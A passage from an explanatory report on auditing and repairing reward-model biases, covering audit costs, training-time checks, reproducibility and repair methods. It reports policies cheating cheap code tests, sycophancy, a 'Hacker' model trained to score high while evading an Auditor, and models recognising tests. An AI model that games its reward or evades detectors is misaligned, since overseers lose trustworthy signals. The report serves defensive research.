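Smaller effects are more expensive to measure, since halving the margin of error requires four times as many pairs. With about 250 pairs per rewriter, the margin of error for the effect of triple spaces was about 0.3 points. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 2,250 pairs per rewriter and raise the cost for one attribute from about $4 to $39. Rare attributes are a separate problem, because the search has to sample more responses to find them. If a word appears in one of every 1,000 responses, the search needs about 3,000 samples for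 a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

After the first audit, repeating the test of 17 attributes on another reward model requires only computing time. The judge's verdict on a pair doesn't depend on the reward model, so a developer can store the edited responses and verdicts and have each new reward model score the same text. If training combines several reward signals in a weighted sum, software can calculate the combined effect from the stored scores without further model calls. The search for unknown biases has to start again, however, because a new reward model may favour attributes that nobody tested on the old one.

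This suggests running the stored tests on every version and the full search less often, for example when the preference data or the base model changes.

### Four points at which to check

Testing the reward model is only part of a routine audit. A fault may enter earlier, with the data, or appear later, when the policy writes responses that nobody sampled beforehand. A developer could check at four points:

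| Stage | What triggers the check | Access needed | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data frozen | A new version of the preference data or training tasks | Response pairs with annotator and time; tasks, tests and reference solutions | Data version, patterns found, the items behind each pattern |
| Reward model trained | A new reward model, or new weights for combining signals | Scores for any text; parameters for a search of internal features | Every score and verdict, with the versions that produced them |
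| Reinforcement learning | A set number of steps, or a sudden rise in reward or in some attribute | Fresh responses, exact grader inputs, each signal's score, a stronger check | Attribute frequencies, cases where the cheap and strong checks disagree |
| Before release | A release candidate or a new system prompt | The finished model and all earlier records | Each unwanted behaviour and its likely source |

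OpenAI has recommended something like the first check. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company's September 2026 guidelines suggest having both software agents and people review reinforcement learning datasets. The guidelines also recommend thresholds that block progress if models too often recognise that they are being tested.

After training a reward model, a developer can compare it with its predecessor as well as search it for faults. Sodhi and colleagues suggest tracking how a reward model's preferences shift as the data change, using the written rubrics that their method extracts. They argue that this makes it easier to decide, before scaling up reinforcement learning, whether to collect new data, retrain the reward model or add another signal.

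OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. The first three checks in the table would fall within the research stage, so a review at the end of that stage would come after the policy had learned from any faulty reward.

Tracing a model's behaviour to what its rewards encouraged, before release, requires unusually broad access. When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, it offered them access to model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, according to a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will also receive records of interventions in training. An internal audit team would need much the same access.

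### Checking fresh responses during training

The third check is the hardest to budget for, because a policy produces new responses at every step. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to allocate a limited number of expensive checks. They trained small language models on programming and arithmetic tasks with a cheap test that the models could cheat. A stronger test could catch the cheating, but they assumed it would be too expensive to run on every response.

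Their method relies on how the training algorithm, GRPO, turns rewards into updates. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. A response that cheats its way to a pass therefore has more influence when few others pass. If $k$ of the $K$ responses in a group pass the cheap test and the rest get the same lower reward, the advantage of each pass, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

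$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}.$$

In a group of 16 responses, a cheating response has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one that passes, and 0.97 if eight pass. Li and colleagues therefore run the strong test first on the groups with the fewest passes, checking every pass in each group, until the budget runs out.

The programming runs began with a model that was already cheating in 24.2% of its responses, and the budget allowed the strong test on about a third of the responses that passed the cheap one. Cheating fell to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same budget rule and penalty, checking groups in random order used about twice as many strong tests and left the cheating rate at 36% to 52% near the end of training. On the arithmetic task, the method used 28% as many strong tests as checking every passing response did, and the resulting models' accuracy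 differed by no more than about two percentage points.

The reward for a detected cheat also mattered. In the programming task, a pass earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. If all the passes in a group are cheats and each one's reward drops to 0.5, every response in the group has the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from that group. Li and colleagues lowered the reward to −2.5, which reverses the push towards cheating. When they gave detected cheats the ordinary failure reward, checking the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than checking random groups.

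A developer may be able to predict whether a given budget will be enough. Li and colleagues took a fixed set of responses from the start of each run and calculated whether training would, on balance, reinforce the cheats or discourage them. In 33 of 39 runs, this correctly predicted whether cheating would be suppressed. The models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters. The analysis also assumes that the strong test is reliable and that the policy doesn't learn to exploit its errors. Those assumptions are plausible when the test checks arithmetic, but much less so when it is a judge model that assesses tone.

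OpenAI's monitoring of its most capable models gives an idea of how much compute continuous checks take at a large company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run the models) that it monitors. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The system looks for dangerous actions rather than biased rewards, but a reward audit could use the same kind of rule. For example, software could alert an engineer and save the responses if a word's frequency doubles within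 a few hundred steps.

### Keeping the test the same

A developer can meaningfully compare two audits only if it knows what changed between them. The record of each audit should therefore include the prompts, sampled responses, edited responses, instructions for the rewriters and judge, and exact version of every model. It should also include settings that look trivial. For example, Wang and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens and discarded incomplete ones, so their search provides little evidence about how the reward model treats very long answers.

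The judge's version matters because the judge helps define what counts as a bias. Suppose an old judge prefers responses with some attribute 48% of the time and its replacement does so 52% of the time. The attribute stops being a bias by Wang and colleagues' definition, although the reward model hasn't changed. A developer should therefore use one dated version of the judge and, before its provider retires that version, have the old and new judges assess the same stored pairs.

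A held-out test set guards against findings that depend on the prompts used in the search. Wang and colleagues' 17 finalists had passed validation on separate prompts, with a corrected p-value below 0.05, but seven of them failed the final test on new prompts. That test also had a stricter threshold, so some of the seven may be real but weaker effects. Still, a developer who stopped after validation would have had seven more findings to investigate, with less reason to trust them.

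### When the same response gets different scores

An audit also has to rule out faults in the software that runs the reward model. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes an early example, in which a user measured how often one reward model agreed with a preference dataset, changing only the number of items the software processed at a time. Agreement was 42.9% with one item, 47.6% with two, and 48.0% with three.

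The maintainers found several causes. One was a software library that mishandled batches for one type of model and gave no warning. When they submitted five copies of the same response together, the scores ranged from −1.98 to −2.74. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that annotators would prefer the highest-scoring copy to the lowest-scoring one 68% of the time, although the two are identical.

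Some software also cut off the end of long inputs, including the final marker at which the model produces its score. The user had chosen the wrong chat template, the format that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. A reward model learns from text in one format, and its scores may be unreliable in another. Many published reward models also output the wrong number of scores.

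With the right template and two changes to how the software prepared text, the model's agreement varied only between 45.2% and 46.1% across batch sizes. The maintainers concluded that an error of 1% to 3% is unavoidable in most results that count how often the chosen response outscores the rejected one. They also began logging the average gap between the two scores, because small numerical changes can more easily reverse a preference when the scores are close. In one example, the gap stayed close to 2.64 points while agreement rose from 76.4% to 77.6%.

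Random noise of this kind largely averages out over hundreds of pairs, but errors linked to length may not. Adding a sentence makes a response more likely to exceed the length limit. If the software then cuts off the final marker, the measured effect of the sentence will come entirely from the cut. Before each audit, and without any judge calls, a developer can score some responses against exact copies of themselves, repeat 100 pairs with a different batch size, and confirm that every input ends where it should.

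### Records that link a behaviour to a reward

OpenAI could trace its model's mentions of goblins to one reward signal because it could see how each signal had scored past responses. If it had stored only the total reward, it would have found that mentioning goblins raised the reward, but not which signal was responsible. A useful log therefore contains, for each response, the task, the system prompt, the training step, the score from every signal and the exact text that each grader received.

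An audit needs a log of the inputs that graders actually received. These are easy to leave out, because in principle software can reconstruct them from the response. But a reconstruction shows only what the graders should have received, so auditors could not have used one to find the error that Redwood Research reviewed, in which OpenAI's graders also received its models' private reasoning.

The log should also record where developers reuse each response. If every response keeps its identifier when it is reused, software can list all the datasets that contain responses from a faulty run. OpenAI could search its fine-tuning data for "goblin", but a word search would not find a fault such as unearned confidence.

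Storage costs little for ordinary chat. At 2,000 tokens each, the 9.8 million responses in the run described above would take up about 80 gigabytes. Long transcripts from models that use tools could need 50 times as much, but storing them would still cost little compared with training. The guidelines reported by The Indian Express recommend keeping such transcripts in write-once storage, so that neither people nor a model with access to the system can alter them later.

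### Overfitting to the audit

A fixed audit becomes less informative as developers use it to steer training. *nostalgebraist's shortform* criticises a process in which a developer runs the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model and adjusts training until the model passes most of them. The final model passes because it was steered to pass, so its results are much weaker evidence that it behaves well elsewhere.

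Part of the problem is luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good reward models and tests them on the same items, with a random error of about one point in each result. The best result will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Testing the top-scoring model on new items removes this bias, because its luck on the old items doesn't carry over.

New items don't help if the audit's judge has the same biases as the judge that guided development. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) analyses this problem for systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Let $b(s)$ be the amount by which the development judge overrates system $s$, for example because it likes long answers, and let $\lambda$ be the share of that bias in the audit's grader. If the grader's other errors average out, then

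$$\text{audited gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_{\text{final}}) - b(s_0)\big],$$

where $s_0$ is the system at the start and $s_{\text{final}}$ is the one the developer selected. Suppose the true improvement is 2 points, and the development judge adds 3 undeserved points because answers have become longer. An audit with the same judge reports a gain of 5 points. A grader with half the bias reports 3.5, however many new prompts the developer writes.

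Using a judge from another company may not solve this, since different models can share a bias. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* points out that tasks with checkable answers provide an independent reference, but only for the property they test. For style and tone, the best available reference is probably a sample of human comparisons that nobody used in development.

A developer could let engineers use one set of tests freely and give a second set to a separate team, which would run it once on each candidate reward model and replace part of it after every release. New prompts take little work to produce. Wang and colleagues had one language model list situations in which a user might raise a topic, and another write several prompts for each situation. Eight situations with eight prompts each would give 64 new prompts. The team should also change the topics, wordings and choice of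 judge over time, because engineers can tune a reward model to any of these that stay the same.

### Open tools

Free software already covers several parts of a routine audit. The `rewardbench` command-line program measures how often a reward model agrees with any preference dataset, and takes one command to install and one to run. Wang and colleagues released the code for their search, including the instructions for generating prompts. For checks during reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues used two open-source training libraries, verl and TRL, in their experiments, so a developer who uses either should be able to add a similar budget of strong tests.

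A developer would still have to connect these programs to its own systems. The software that starts a training run must identify which dataset and reward model the run uses, launch the right checks when either changes, and store the results with the run. Much of this is ordinary engineering, and it would probably cost more than the first few audits.

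## What should developers do when an audit finds a bias?

Developers should repair some biases before training, watch for others while the policy trains, and leave the rest alone. An audit may return a dozen findings, and each repair takes time and can damage the reward model in other ways. The choice for each finding depends on whether it is real, whether the policy is likely to learn the behaviour the bias rewards, how much harm that behaviour would do, and how far training has gone.

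### Is the finding real, and will the behaviour spread?

A finding is real if it holds on new prompts and people agree that the attribute doesn't deserve the reward it gets. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) show why the human comparison matters. They edited responses to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Four reward models scored the edited and plain versions, and three people compared the versions in each of 100 pairs per feature.

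The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, so this preference does not indicate a serious bias. The gap was larger for jargon, which the reward models preferred in 47.5% of pairs and people chose in only 20.9%. A search like Wang and colleagues', which requires an attribute to raise the score on average, might have discarded jargon before any judge saw it. The human check was cheap, at $300 per feature for 300 judgements.

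To estimate whether a real bias will spread, a developer can sample the starting policy and measure the share $p$ of responses with the attribute. By the formula for the optimal policy, an attribute that adds $b$ points to otherwise typical responses will exceed a share $q$ if

$$b > \beta\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right].$$

Suppose 0.1% of responses have the attribute, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the developer would tolerate the attribute in 5% of responses. The threshold is then 0.40 points. If 1% of responses already have the attribute, the threshold is 0.17 points. Best-of-16 sampling is a useful second check because this calculation leaves out other qualities that tend to occur with the attribute.

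Developers have to judge harm over many conversations as well as in a single response, because some faults, like the goblins, matter only when repeated.

Repairing the reward model achieves less the later in training it happens. Before training, the developer can change the reward model and lose little more than the time this takes. During a run, a corrected reward model stops encouraging the behaviour but may not remove it. If the corrected reward neither favours nor penalises the behaviour, only the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards how it originally behaved, and that pull is weak when the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ is small. Returning to a checkpoint from before the behaviour spread is safer. Once training has finished, repairing the reward model does not change the existing policy, so the developer has to retrain the policy or decide whether to release it with the fault.

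### A decision table

The rules below are a synthesis of the evidence on audits and training, not a published standard.

| Finding | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on new prompts, or people don't object to the attribute even when it is frequent | Accept and record | Accept and record |
| Real and mild, with little chance of spreading | Watch during training | Watch |
| Real and mild, but common or likely to spread | Repair | Watch, and repair if its frequency passes a set limit |
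| Real and harmful, but absent from the policy's samples | Repair | Watch closely, and stop the run if it appears |
| Real and harmful, and common or increasing | Repair | Stop the run |

Triple spaces probably belong in the second row, and goblins in the third. A penalty for refusing dangerous requests belongs in the last row if the policy already complies with some of those requests. "Watch" should mean that software counts how often the attribute appears and alerts a named engineer when the count reaches a limit set before the run. Otherwise developers can easily raise the limit once the run has become expensive.

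Under the rules in the table, developers must repair a harmful behaviour before training even if it is absent from the sampled responses, because a few hundred samples can't rule out a rare behaviour. If none of 300 responses shows it, its true share could still be as high as 1%.

### Who can waive a gate?

A developer can enforce the "repair" and "stop" decisions with a gate, a rule that prevents the next stage of development until the reward model passes a check or a named person waives it. A waiver can be reasonable, for example when the repair would do more damage than the bias or when the run is a small experiment whose model nobody will release.

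Neither the engineer who built the reward model nor the manager responsible for the training schedule should be able to grant the waiver, since both have an interest in continuing. The person responsible for the model's behaviour could decide alone when the bias is mild, but a safety lead outside the training team should also have to agree when it is harmful. This division is a proposal, prompted partly by OpenAI's decision to launch the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

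A waiver should state the finding, the reason for continuing and the measurement result that would cancel it. It should lapse when the reward model, the weights of the combined signals or the starting policy changes, because any of these changes can make a negligible bias important.

### Removing a signal or filtering the data

If a single signal causes the problem and the developer knows which one, they can remove it, as OpenAI did with the reward that favoured creature words. This takes almost no effort before training, but it also removes any useful behaviour the signal encouraged.

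Filtering preference data is more selective. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data behind the four reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one response used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. To balance 1,000 pairs in which only one response is structured, a developer would have to discard 310 of the 655 in which annotators chose the structured response. Annotators may have chosen many of those responses because a list suited the question, so the filter would also discard sound judgements.

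Filtering the training data can also overcorrect a bias. Fein and colleagues tested several recent reward models whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. On school mathematics problems, some of these models penalised length so heavily that they scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

### Subtracting a penalty from the score

A developer who can measure an attribute $a(y)$ can leave the reward model alone and correct its output:

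$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - c\,a(y).$$

In the example from the first section, lists had an unwanted advantage of 0.41 points. Setting $c = 0.41$, with $a(y) = 1$ for lists and 0 otherwise, removes the average advantage. But it also takes 0.41 points from a recipe with numbered steps, where the list is useful.

*RLPR* (2025) adapts its correction to each question. It starts with the probability that a model assigns to the reference answer after writing out its reasoning. Because some answers are easy to guess without reasoning, the method subtracts the probability that the model assigns when it skips the reasoning, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. If reasoning raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.7, the reward is 0.1, and if it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is 0.3. Because of the lower limit, reasoning that makes the answer less likely gets a reward of zero, the same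 as reasoning that changes nothing.

Penalties need almost no computing, but choosing $c$ is hard. Developers often fit length penalties to responses from many prompts together. Prompts that need long answers may also produce unusually high or low scores, which can hide the effect of length among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both depend on comparing answers to the same prompt, so Fein and colleagues warn that a correction can look successful across all prompts but fail in those comparisons.

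### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Their alternative changes the reward model's activations. To find the direction that represents uncertainty, for example, they collect activations for answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure" and for the same answers stated plainly. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the probe $\mathbf{p}$. They then subtract that direction from every activation $\mathbf{h}$:

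$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

If the reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the activations $\mathbf{h}$ with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the score falls by $\alpha(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{p})$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is the probe direction. For example, if $\alpha = 1$, the activation along the probe is 2 and the weight in that direction is 0.6, the response loses 1.2 points. Developers can apply this penalty without a formula for measuring uncertainty in text.

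The method reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and the position of an answer. In best-of-64 sampling across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and score within each prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. With all the corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this non-inferior, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the top five models on the leaderboard.

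The correction failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the five models still favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The correction couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Preferences for the style of a particular language model also appear too complicated for a single direction to capture.

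The correction can also backfire if its strength $\alpha$ is too high. In another test, the researchers measured the correlation between one reward model's preference for confident wording and the correctness of the answer. It rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with $\alpha = 1$, but fell to 0.01 with $\alpha = 1.5$. For another model, $\alpha = 1$ was already too strong and lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. The correction may also shift the problem to another attribute, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that this type of correction passes an audit of the targeted feature by construction.

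*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the final weights $\mathbf{w}$ and sets the strength of each edit automatically. For each attribute, it chooses the edit that changes scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the stored edits by how strongly each attribute affects the scores, without needing to know which responses people preferred. Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%, while a retraining method reached 56.8%. Style favours the wrong answer in these comparisons, so the gain is weak evidence about accuracy on ordinary pairs. The software chooses which bias to correct, but only from a list that someone wrote beforehand.

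### Retraining on contrasting pairs

Counterfactual data augmentation adds training examples that teach the reward model a different preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues used it after comparing human and model preferences on their edited pairs. On average, people slightly disliked the five features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36). The imbalances in the training data may explain part of this difference, but confirming that would require training a reward model on balanced data.

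To build the new examples, the researchers found training pairs in which neither response had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response and left the chosen one unchanged. Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response 1.0 and the rejected one 0.2, but jargon adds 1.5 points. After the edit, the rejected response scores 1.7, higher than the chosen one. The training loss for the pair rises from 0.37 to 1.10, and training can reduce it by shrinking the bonus for jargon.

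The researchers made 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature and fine-tuned each reward model on them. For structure and jargon, they also added some ordinary pairs. The changes below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in how often the reward model prefers the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
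| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Only vagueness and jargon show a clear improvement in agreement with people. The three people who judged vagueness were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed expert knowledge. Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed, though they fell by about 0.9% when the researchers treated length, jargon and vagueness together. That benchmark is easy for current models, so it could miss some damage.

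The main side effect is overcorrection, as the results for structure and sycophancy show. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in the losing response, so the reward model can learn that it is always bad. The original models already preferred structure about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often than people did, so reducing either preference moved them away from human choices. A developer might want this for sycophancy, because a reward model stricter than its annotators may be better for users. For structure, a safer design would include pairs in which the structured response is the better one.

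### From discovery to repair

Counterfactual augmentation requires developers to name the bias first. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) connect it to an automated search for biases. They train a language model to read a prompt and two scored responses, then describe specific behaviours that may explain the higher score, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

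The explainer first trains on 4,825 examples with explanations written by GPT-4o. It then writes explanations for 4,000 more pairs of responses. To test each explanation, another language model adds the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Further training makes the explainer more likely to write explanations that pass.

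For RM-Mistral-7B, an open-weight reward model, about 45% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. An edit that moved scores up or down at random would pass both about 25% of the time, since any change in the right direction counts, however small. Some edits also change more than the stated behaviour. In one example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the low-scoring answer contradicts itself about whether they have wings. The edit to make it "directly answer the question" adds a statement that cattle cannot fly. This raises the score by 2.7 points, but it also makes the answer clearer and more accurate.

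To look for biases, He and colleagues ran the explainer on 50 pairs. They kept a behaviour only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with people about the pair. Requiring disagreement is useful for triage because it excludes behaviours that helped the reward model make a choice people agreed with. Another language model grouped and filtered the results into six mechanisms. The examples below all alter the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

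| Mechanism in RM-Mistral-7B | What the edited answer does |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the same estimate in a longer sentence |
| Polished prestige style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate an accuracy level of" |
| Contextual mirroring | Begins by restating the user's earlier result |
| Scope broadening | Mentions precision and recall, which the user hadn't asked about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can" with "should" |
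| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence of 80–90% in the estimate |

The list is based on few examples. If the reward model disagreed with people about 30% of the 50 pairs, only 15 pairs could have contributed to the list.

For each mechanism, GPT-4o added the behaviour to the rejected responses in 500 preference pairs. A separate check kept only pairs in which the chosen response was still better and only the rejected response showed the behaviour. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of 3,000 pairs remained. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and retrained the reward model on the mixture. They did the same for two other reward models, using the mechanisms found in each. As a control, they trained each model on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary.

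| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| | JudgeBench | 58.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| | JudgeBench | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
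| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| | JudgeBench | 70.7 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

The first two tests measure resistance to bias, and JudgeBench measures general ability. In the control, ordinary data alone produced more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench for every model. The targeted pairs added 2.5 to 3.1 points for the two older models and only 0.4 for Skywork's. Skywork's model also became slightly worse at resisting sycophantic answers, falling from 79.5% to 77.1%. A developer who already has a strong reward model should expect a small gain and check each category separately.

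The computing requirements are modest. Training a small explainer takes about three and a half hours on one A100 GPU, plus the calls for rewriting and checking responses.

### Reducing suspicious rewards during training

All the repairs so far correct the reward before the policy trains on it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a separate detector and use it throughout the run. They start with two models. The Hacker is a language model rewarded for scoring high and avoiding detection. The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's activations as input and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good.

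The Auditor's good examples are responses that people preferred. Its bad examples come from the Hacker, but a high-scoring response from the Hacker may be good too. The researchers therefore select responses that score higher than the preferred one and whose activations differ from the rejected response's in an unusual direction, compared with the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. The Hacker and Auditor improve against each other while the reward model stays fixed. When the real policy trains, its reward is

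$$R' = R \times A^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ controls how severely suspicion reduces the reward. On average, the Auditor gave genuine responses a probability of 0.89 and exploitative ones 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, responses with those probabilities would keep 79% and 4% of their reward.

This formula works only with positive scores. If an exploitative response scored −4, multiplying by 0.04 would raise its reward to −0.16. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer would have to rescale them first.

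Beigi and colleagues compared the method with retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Policy | Sycophancy rate | Average length in tokens | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Trained on the original reward | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Trained on a retrained reward model | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
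| Trained with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

In the sycophancy experiment, helpfulness was 78.6 with the Auditor and 79.2 with the original reward, while retraining the reward model reduced it to 70.4. The Auditor succeeded on sycophancy even though the linear probes failed there. But on the code tests, nearly one in five responses still cheated, far more than before reinforcement learning.

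The Auditor misclassified 4% to 7% of genuine responses, and setting $\gamma$ too high suppressed good behaviour along with bad. The Auditor needs training on a similar kind of task, but not a description of each bias. Auditors transferred fairly well between sycophancy and length, but poorly between either of these and code. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations and about 72 hours on eight A40 GPUs.

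The method may not help when the flaw is in the preference data, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. If annotators consistently voted against refusals, the Auditor's examples of good responses would reflect the same preference, and the Auditor might not flag a policy that stopped refusing.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Cost | Main side effect | What the developer must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
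| Remove a signal | Very low before training | Loses the signal's useful effects | Which signal is responsible |
| Filter the data | A data search and a new reward model | Can create the opposite bias | Which pairs contain the pattern |
| Penalise the score | Very low | Penalises the attribute where it is useful | How to measure the attribute, and its effect on the score |
| Edit activations or final weights | Contrasting examples, but no retraining of the reward model | Can remove useful information | The attribute, and the reward model's parameters |
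| Retrain on contrasting pairs | Hundreds of rewrites and a short training run | Can teach that the attribute is always bad | The attribute, and when people want it |
| Use an adversarial Auditor | Days of GPU time and more complicated training | Reduces the reward for some good responses | The kind of task, and the reward model's activations |

Looking for a faulty signal or dataset is a sensible first step, because correcting it also protects later reward models built from it. If the source is unclear, a penalty or linear edit suits surface features such as length, and contrasting pairs suit content that software can't easily measure, such as invented quotations. An Auditor is worth using mainly when developers expect the policy to find exploits that nobody has described. If people want the favored feature in some answers but not others, none of these repairs works well until developers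 have collected examples of both.

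## How can developers tell whether a repair worked?

Developers can train a policy or select responses with both the original and the repaired reward, then compare the results on more than the bias they wanted to fix. Rerunning the audit that found the bias isn't enough, because a repair designed to remove the bias from that audit's responses will normally pass the audit, whatever it does to the policy.

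In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what an audit of a reward model can miss. They distinguish the prompts and responses on which a developer checks the reward model (the audit distribution) from the responses a policy writes after training on the reward (the policy-induced distribution). They are mainly concerned with bias substitution, in which repairing one bias leads the policy to exploit another.

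### Five possible outcomes

The researchers compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the repaired reward. They measure whether average true quality or the average of any other unwanted feature changed. A feature is unwanted, or "spurious" in their terms, if it makes no difference to true quality when the other features are held fixed.

| Average true quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
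|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

The table does not include the targeted feature, so a length repair that makes responses shorter but no better, and changes nothing else, counts as having no effect. The definitions also ignore direction, so a length repair that reduced flattery would count as having a "side effect". Developers should therefore record whether each feature increased or decreased, as well as the label.

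### A repair that makes another bias worse

Suppose a reward model scores responses by adding their length and confidence, each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Both features are normally distributed, with a correlation of −0.6. A negative correlation is plausible because language models often hedge and elaborate more when they are unsure.

For normally distributed features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and reward weights $c$, the formula for the optimal policy implies that training shifts the averages by $\Sigma c/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. With both weights at 1, the shifts in length and confidence are

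$$\frac{1}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.6\\ -0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\ 0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The developer now removes the length weight:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.6\\ -0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 1\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix}-0.6\\ 1.0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, training made responses 0.4 standard deviations longer before the repair and 0.6 shorter after it. The rise in confidence grew from 0.4 to 1.0. The original reward for length had offset part of the reward for confidence, because long responses tend to be hedged.

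An audit would miss this if it used regression to estimate how much the score depends on each feature with the other held fixed. It would report weights of 1 for length and 1 for confidence before the repair, and 0 and 1 afterwards. Both reports describe the reward model correctly, but they suggest that the repair removed the length bias and left confidence alone.

Developers would get more warning by measuring the correlation between score and length on the starting model's own responses. This correlation changes from 0.45 to −0.60 after the repair, because the repaired reward gives higher scores to confident responses, which are usually short.

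### Why no audit score is enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from the audit distribution can always distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. The result applies to ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations and any combination of them, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the audit.

The proof changes only the starting model. Let the reward give a weight of 1 each to length, confidence and accuracy, and let true quality depend on accuracy alone. The repair removes the length weight. By the same formula as before, confidence then changes by minus its correlation with length, divided by $\beta$, and true quality changes by minus the correlation between accuracy and length, divided by $\beta$. Four starting models give four different outcomes:

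| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5/β | +0.5/β | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5/β | −0.25/β | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

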